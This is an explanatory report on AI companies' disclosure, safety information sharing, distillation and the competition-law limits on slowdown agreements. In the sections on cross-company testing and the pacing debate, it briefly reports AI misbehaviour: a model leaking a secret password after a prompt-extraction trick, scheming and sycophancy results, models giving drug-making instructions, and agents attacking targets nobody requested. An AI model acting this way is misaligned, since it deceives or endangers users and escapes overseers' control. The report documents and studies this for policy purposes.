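In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks.) They used indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as the main sources of its training data. They contacted 23 companies and gave 13 of them a score out of 100. Seven of the 13 reported on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

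| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66), Writer | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The average across all 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The score fell partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and no longer relied entirely on companies' own reports. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

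Companies said least about their training data, computing power, and how people use their products. They said more about safety tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can pass without having the ability or restraint the test is supposed to measure.

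In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, with about five times as many points on the data, labour and computing behind their models. This may be because corporate buyers ask more questions before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but see no reward for a high one.

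The index measures what companies disclose about their products and provides little information about unpublished research. A company could score well while keeping its best safety technique secret, or score badly because it won't name its data sources, even if it publishes excellent safety papers.

### Why companies hide reasoning traces

Developers have a strong commercial reason to hide reasoning traces, because the traces make distillation more effective. A rival that wants to copy a model's skill at mathematics can send it 100,000 hard problems and train its own model on the replies. If the replies include traces, the new model can learn the steps to each answer, which it would otherwise have to work out during training.

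In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. They listed extracting reasoning traces among Chinese companies' advanced tactics, and accused DeepSeek of targeting American models' reasoning abilities to train its R1 and V3 models.

Companies have other reasons to hide traces. A trace may contain a dangerous procedure that the model then refuses to give in its answer. A company that shows traces to customers will also be tempted to train the model to write presentable ones, which would then reveal less about what the model is doing.

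OpenAI's 2025 tests of Claude models, described below, show what outside researchers lose when they cannot see a model's reasoning traces. The testers could see Claude's traces. In one test, Claude Opus 4's instructions contained a password it was to keep secret, and the tester asked it to repeat all its instructions. In its trace, the model identified the trick and worked out that it should return an empty reply, but it then revealed the password. Someone who saw only the reply would probably conclude that the trick had fooled the model, and might train it to recognise tricks, which it could already do.

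Traces can also show whether a model treats a task as a possible test. Without them, researchers have trouble telling whether a model behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. Still, traces are an imperfect guide. In the password example, the trace described one plan and the model did something else. Companies can reduce the harm of withholding traces by showing them in full to trusted outside evaluators, but most scientists would still have to work without them.

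### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, runs the main private channel for safety findings. Its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share certain information with each other. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

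- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse);
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

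A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and producing training data to correct a known weakness. If OpenAI shares a new jailbreak, for example, Anthropic can train Claude to resist it but may not use the information to improve Claude as a product in other ways. This restriction makes sharing less risky for the company that shares first. It is hard to know whether anyone checks compliance, because the Forum has not published the agreement.

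The categories cover attacks and dangers much better than remedies. For example, a training method that makes models more honest doesn't clearly belong in any of them, although it may be the most useful thing one company could tell another. A company might also prefer to keep such a method to itself as a selling point.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and had used it to strengthen their models. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either honest or harmful purposes. The update is evidence that the arrangement works, but it gives no number of exchanges, no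 breakdown by company and no example of a fault that one member fixed because another had warned it.

The agreement does not include Mistral, xAI, any Chinese developer, governments, universities or outside evaluators. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first and is exploring what it could share with governments. It also argues that telling another company about a problem should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true, but an industry body has an obvious interest in saying so, and exempting these disclosures could leave six companies aware of a danger that no government knows about.

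Companies can also share findings outside the agreement. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found prompts that got around some restrictions on Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5. Both companies belong to the Forum, jailbreaks are in the agreement's first category, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive discussed the matter with US officials, and that these talks prompted the Trump administration to bar foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic, which had foreign nationals on its staff, switched the model off for everyone.

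Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that the technique could affect other companies' models too. Amazon may have been right that the government needed to know. But a company that has seen a rival's product become unavailable worldwide over a jailbreak has a new reason to be careful about what it tells anyone.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

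OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged research more openly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write a trace before answering. The testers used Anthropic's ordinary public interface, but each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

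| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores, level with o3 |
| Obeying the developer when the user gives conflicting instructions | Slightly better than o3, and further ahead of the other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini overall |
| Avoiding false statements, without tools such as web browsing | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements |
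| Avoiding scheming, meaning deceiving or working against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3, the best of OpenAI's models; Opus 4 did worse when it could reason first |

The comparisons are rough. The test of conflicting instructions gave Claude an advantage because OpenAI used prompts it had collected for defeating its own models. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and noted that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's.

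Anthropic's half of the joint tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). Techzine reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious, but they too were often sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

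Anthropic's tests helped OpenAI learn things it could not easily have learned alone, because some covered situations OpenAI had not tried, such as those in which a model might act as a whistleblower. OpenAI also found the tests straightforward to run and thought that common tools would make them easier still.

The exchange had little effect on decisions to release models, however. Both companies tested only models that the public could already use, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out on 27 August. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. A regular exchange would need terms that survive such a dispute, and would do more good if it took place before release.

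### Cooperation against distillation

Companies find it easier to share information when doing so protects their revenue. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models. They planned to work together to detect this copying, known as distillation, and to report on it publicly. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, describes the three companies as competing intensely for market share.

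OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all lose money when a cheaper copy of their work reaches the market, and they can report copying without admitting a fault in their own models. They also need each other's records. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies spreading their requests across several American suppliers and switching automatically when one blocks them. An account that looks ordinary to OpenAI may look suspicious once Google and Anthropic report similar ones. None of these incentives applies when a company warns that its own model deceives users, because the warning helps rivals and most of the embarrassment falls on the company that gives it.

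The cooperation may improve safety somewhat, since a distilled copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. But it could also lead companies to pass each other large amounts of customer data. FDD expects fear of breaking competition law to hold companies back. The US government had proposed a centre where AI companies could exchange warnings with each other and with officials, but in February 2026 an official said there was no timetable for setting it up.

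Five months later, in its September advisory, the US government made the accusation itself, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that the advisory also lists the American models each company targeted. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that since at least late 2024 the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They say companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and hid behind grey-market go-betweens known as "transfer stations".

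The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

They also say that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and makes development much faster and training cheaper. The accusations make it harder to include Chinese developers in any exchange of safety findings, because American companies would have to share test methods, and perhaps traces, with developers that the US government accuses of copying them.

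### When withholding protects the public

One good reason to keep some safety research private is that it can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as a way of making AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, and the profits paid for more capability research. Better methods for supervising a model on tasks too hard for people to check can similarly help developers train more capable models. Publishing such work may speed up careless competitors as well as careful ones.

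The other reason is that a finding can help attackers, as with the cryptography weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a quick software fix won't remove them, and everyone who relies on the affected schemes has to replace those schemes. An attacker could start using the method as soon as it was public. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had early warning and plenty of engineers, expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and many banks and hospitals will surely take longer.

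The companies defend the research on the grounds that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attempts to break it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for continuing to look for weaknesses, but it also means that keeping them secret only delays adversaries.

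The companies' claims have received a little outside confirmation since their statement. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so at least one foreign government knows more than the public does. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the centre also confirmed that the flaws affect algorithms in current use.

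On balance the companies were right to withhold the method, but their statement would be more convincing if they said when they might publish. People who find flaws in software commonly give the maker a deadline, often 90 days, and then release the details. Ninety days would be reckless here, but a date for reconsidering would reassure scientists that the secrecy is temporary. The companies are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is sensible too, but it may make the models less useful to honest cryptographers outside the two companies who want to test replacements for that cryptography.

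### Shared alerts in the Paris Call

In November 2026 several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to warn each other of serious incidents. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting. The text, as given in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The alerts would cover serious cyber incidents, cases where people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. They could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

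The detailed wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about them, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A company could keep to all of this without sending a single alert. The signatories make a firmer promise to publish the non-sensitive results of safety tests in a standard format and put them in a shared public collection, which could do more to help people compare models. But they do not say who decides what counts as sensitive. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk, and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth.

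Lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which may explain some of the difference. The United States and China are on neither list. Google and Meta, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign in Paris. Mistral and Hugging Face did, though neither belongs to the Forum. No Chinese developer has signed the declaration or belongs to the Forum.

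## Competition law and agreements between AI companies

Companies that want to slow AI development together, or even discuss doing so, have to consider competition law (antitrust law in the US), which exists to stop rivals from cooperating at their customers' expense. In Gan's model of the AI race, a common limit on speed makes the companies safer but also raises their joint profit, and competition authorities are suspicious of agreements between rivals that have this effect.

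### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

It also applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down alone does not break it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, cites OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit what they sell.

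Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals made such an agreement, the court does not consider whether they had good reasons for it.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can reply that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits. The court then weighs the harms against the benefits. Such a case can take years, but it gives the companies a chance to justify their agreement.

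A successful plaintiff receives three times the loss. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made an AI subscription worth $1 less per month to each of 10 million customers for a year. The loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million.

### Why a slowdown can look like a limit on output

If three oil companies agree to pump less, petrol becomes scarcer and drivers pay more. AI companies that agree to postpone their next models are likewise agreeing to offer customers less. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court would find a coordinated pause illegal per se if it saw the pause as an output limit.

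Felstead cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that limits on output between rivals are ordinarily illegal per se. But the Court judged the limit in that case, on televised college football, under the rule of reason instead, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still struck the limit down. AI companies could also ask for the rule of reason because their situation is unusual, but they clearly can sell AI models without agreeing to pause.

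Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so courts could not make an exception for engineering.

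Felstead thinks a court might treat AI companies more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. Companies would still do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. An agreement that made safety results comparable, for example, would give companies more reason to compete on safety. A pause is much harder to defend this way.

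### Three agreements compared

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists many ways AI companies could cooperate, from reporting near misses to pooling computing power. The legal risk depends mainly on whether the companies give up any freedom to develop and sell their products.

Suppose Google finds a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to attack a power station, and warns OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Nobody has agreed to sell less or charge more, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the benefit of the warning is obvious. The warning becomes riskier if Google's engineers add that the repair will delay the next Gemini model by a month, because OpenAI then learns that it can slow down too. Rivals who regularly exchange release dates can settle into a slower pace without formally agreeing to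 one. A warning that contains only the prompt, its effects and a possible remedy carries little risk.

The companies might design a common test for dangerous abilities, to run before each release. If they publish the test and each company decides for itself what to do with the results, a court would probably treat it as an industry standard and apply the rule of reason. The companies would have a good case as long as other developers could also use the test. Google could easily afford a test that costs $5 million to run, but that cost could keep a start-up out of the market.

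If the companies also promised not to release any model that fails, the legal risk would rise sharply, because their agreement could keep products from customers. That promise would also make the test most useful for safety. The companies could reduce the risk by letting each developer set its own pass mark, but a developer in a hurry could then set a low one.

Finally, suppose the companies agree to cap the pace of training, say by waiting at least three months after finishing one model before starting on a stronger one. This is the riskiest of the three agreements because it delays products whether or not anyone has found a fault in them. The companies could argue that they are limiting research, not sales, since customers can still buy every existing model. But people who pay for AI by the month are partly paying for improvements, and a court may well consider slower improvement a limit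 on output.

The design of a pause also matters. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others. The other developers then stop work on similar models. They all resume once the problem has been investigated and fixed and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

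Antitrust law is hardly a concern if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. A formal agreement between developers to pause could be illegal per se. As an intermediate option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's product.

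Companies are more likely to keep to a pause if they make firm commitments, check on each other and punish cheating. These measures would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but the companies would have less reason to trust it.

Competition law can also be an obstacle to less ambitious plans. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes companies that want to give the US government more than the 30 days it now asks for to examine a new model before release. A company that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. If they all agreed to wait longer, they would be delaying their products together, which could break the law. The same problem arises if they agree to sell powerful new models only to trusted customers at first, to make it harder for Chinese developers to copy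 them.

### The position in the European Union

EU law reaches similar results through a prohibition with an exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions agreements to limit "technical development". It allows an agreement that meets four conditions: it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Companies that agree to slow AI development can therefore try to justify their agreement under EU law, even if a US court would condemn it per se.

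EU law is more favourable to joint research. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, states that consumers can generally expect to benefit from such research. The regulation automatically permits many research agreements, but it covers agreements between competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it generally excludes agreements that limit output. The leading AI developers might well exceed that share together, and would then have to rely on the four conditions.

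Common standards also carry the risk that companies will agree to do less than they could. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. AI companies that set a safety standard together could likewise agree on a low one, so that none would have to spend more than the others.

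### Existing protections and a proposed safe harbour

US law protects some cooperation between rivals, but little of that protection extends to a pause.

| Protection | What it offers | Its main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government pay only the actual loss, not three times as much | It excludes agreements that restrict output, and suits formal ventures better than a quick exchange between engineers |
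| Review letters from the Justice Department, or advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Officials tell companies how they view a particular plan | They often take months, and customers and states can still sue |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies may share cyber threats and defences without breaking antitrust law | It covers traditional cybersecurity, not risks such as a model that helps make biological weapons |
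| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill of July 2026 | Companies could share information about listed AI risks, help each other deal with them and delay models together | Congress would first have to pass it, and companies would have to prove good faith |

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines, and several groups have urged the agencies to cover AI safety in them.

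New guidelines or letters would give companies limited protection, because they would show only how federal officials intend to act. State attorneys general and ordinary customers could still bring their own cases. The government faced this problem before, when the two agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained unsure, and in 2015 Congress passed the cybersecurity act.

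Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already covers part of AI safety research, while Just Security considers the act too narrow. It probably covers a stolen password or a break-in at a data centre, but probably not a training method that accidentally teaches models to lie. The act is also temporary, and it lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress extended it.

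Felstead suggests amending the research act so that companies can limit output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability. They would have to do so openly and for a limited time, and officials could review the decision. The bill of July 2026, which has sponsors from both parties, follows the model of the cybersecurity act. It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft of AI models, including by distillation, or their use as weapons, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security;
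- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks;
- weak security that creates one of these risks, or that one of the four countries exploits.

Companies that wanted to delay a model together would have to notify the Justice Department first. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address one of the six risks. They would also need internal controls on how they used what they learned from each other. A judge could still stop a delay that was likely to increase the danger.

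The word "exclusive" could cause trouble because companies often have both safety and commercial reasons for what they do. Stopping distillation, for example, would also protect their revenue. But without the word, almost any agreement with some safety benefit might qualify. The bill would also give little protection to a general cap on the pace of training unless the companies could connect the cap to a listed risk, most likely AI that improves itself.

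### From the call to slow down to the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

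Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei described some forms of the second as "legally challenging" and asked for the government's help. Officials would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to take part in the companies' talks (essay quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

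Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, all responded favourably the same day. Altman later added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements, but did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this statement to two days after the essay. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

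President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them.

On 18 September, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

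The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

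The plaintiffs' first difficulty will be proving that there was an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and Amodei presented coordination as still needing the government's support. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests private talks, but they would need to show that the companies discussed how fast to develop AI, and not only how to test it.

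The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers got worse products than they would otherwise have had, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better ones. By early December the press had reported no ruling in the case. Still, the companies' lawyers now know that a few favourable public statements can lead to a lawsuit within a week.

### The White House Accord and Amodei's November proposals

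On 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were the four defendants (SpaceXAI through its parent, SpaceX), Meta and Nvidia. The same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight that each company accepted: internal controls on its most advanced models, internal audits of those controls, external audits by an independent firm, and supervision by its board. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,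 project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord carries little antitrust risk because the companies promised to supervise themselves and, as Gan points out, remained free to go as fast as they liked. If they had promised to slow down, Trump's signature would not have protected them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' approval does not make an illegal agreement legal. This also limits the waiver Amodei requested. The Justice Department and the FTC could promise not to sue, but only Congress could prevent another case like *Buist*.

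In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for Congress based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limits, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, and announced that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards the framework.

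A law of this kind would largely avoid the antitrust problem. As Felstead explains, companies that obey the same legal requirement are not conspiring with each other. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed between themselves on a 90-day wait, they could face another lawsuit, but Congress could impose the same wait on both.

### Whether companies need an exemption

Some critics think companies are asking for protection they do not need. Altman's reply and much of what the companies already do support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, all without an exemption for AI safety. Under the rule of reason, a company that shares a jailbreak or publishes a test faces little legal risk.

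Others suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. Amodei gives critics some help in his September essay, where he promises developers more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competition lawyer could read that as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

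Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the *Buist* plaintiffs, objects on safety grounds, warning that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decide how to control it through private agreements. Both objections apply even if Amodei is sincere, because a less honest chief executive may succeed him and would inherit the same exemption.

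Supporters of an exemption reply that lawyers stop useful cooperation even when a court would probably allow it. A company gains little from warning a rival, while a lawsuit could take years and cost a lot of money. Just Security adds that engineers need to act within days, but lawyers have to examine the facts of each case, so busy researchers may not even ask for permission. Smaller companies, which have fewer lawyers, may find this harder. Felstead wants only a narrow exemption, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

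The best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation between AI companies is the testimony of Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. He said that antitrust law had made members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a main reason for not cooperating more. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers' advice had made some companies hesitate to share information about cyber threats.

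Most of these people have an interest in the answer. Meserole speaks for companies that an exemption would protect, and the Just Security article comes from people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the July bill's sponsors on it. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that wants to keep a safety finding to itself can say its lawyers advised against sharing it, and outsiders have no way to check.

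The companies' behaviour is also mixed evidence of whether legal doubt limits cooperation. Meserole says Forum members have at least discussed how to identify distillation, so the doubt did not stop them altogether, though it may have kept them from planning a joint response. Felstead thinks the same doubt might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025, but the companies could have wanted to keep their unreleased products private.

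Nobody has published a count of the exchanges that lawyers refused, or compared how much companies shared about cyber threats before and after the 2015 act. Companies could provide better evidence by listing the safety projects they abandoned on legal advice and asking the Justice Department to review one of them. Quick approval would weaken the case for an exemption, while a refusal or a six-month wait would make it much stronger.

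On present evidence, legal uncertainty probably does little to prevent simple warnings, hinders joint action against threats such as distillation, and seriously obstructs any agreement on the speed of AI development. The July bill would help with joint action. For limits on speed, a law that binds every developer seems better than an exemption from competition law, because it would also answer Karpf's objection that the companies should not set the pace themselves.

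## Trade secrets and laws that require disclosure

A law that binds every AI developer avoids the antitrust problem, but officials can enforce it only if they know what developers are doing. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have therefore passed laws that require developers to publish information about their models. Most of these laws let companies withhold trade secrets, which can include much of what a safety regulator would want to read.

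### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law and California law define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. An early draft of New York's AI safety law, published by the New York State Senate, uses the standard wording for the first requirement: "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known". Because potential value is enough, an idea that has never earned any money can qualify. Information does not qualify if a rival could easily find it by proper means, such as reading published papers.

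Companies don't register trade secrets. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that often nobody knows whether information qualifies as a trade secret until a court decides, and that almost any information can qualify. Hattingh's examples for AI companies include model designs, training data, computing power, research ideas and business plans. Even the fact that a company is working on a particular ability, or has achieved it, could be a trade secret. Other developers and governments would need this information if they had agreed to limit that ability.

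Knowledge of what does not work can also be a trade secret. A company might spend three months and $20 million finding out that a new way of training models to be honest only teaches them to hide their lies better. A rival that knew this would save that time and money, so the finding has commercial value as long as it stays secret. But if the company says nothing, other safety teams may use the method without noticing the fault.

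Test methods can also qualify as trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic idea alone. A company with such a test could black out the whole description and still comply with a disclosure law that protects trade secrets.

The requirement to take reasonable steps to keep information secret gives companies a legal reason to be secretive. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that information about the company's data was a trade secret, citing confidentiality terms for every employee, time-limited access only for those who needed it, and simulated break-ins. A company that told a rival about a safety method without a confidentiality agreement would weaken any later claim that the method was secret.

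### Why AI companies prefer secrecy to patents

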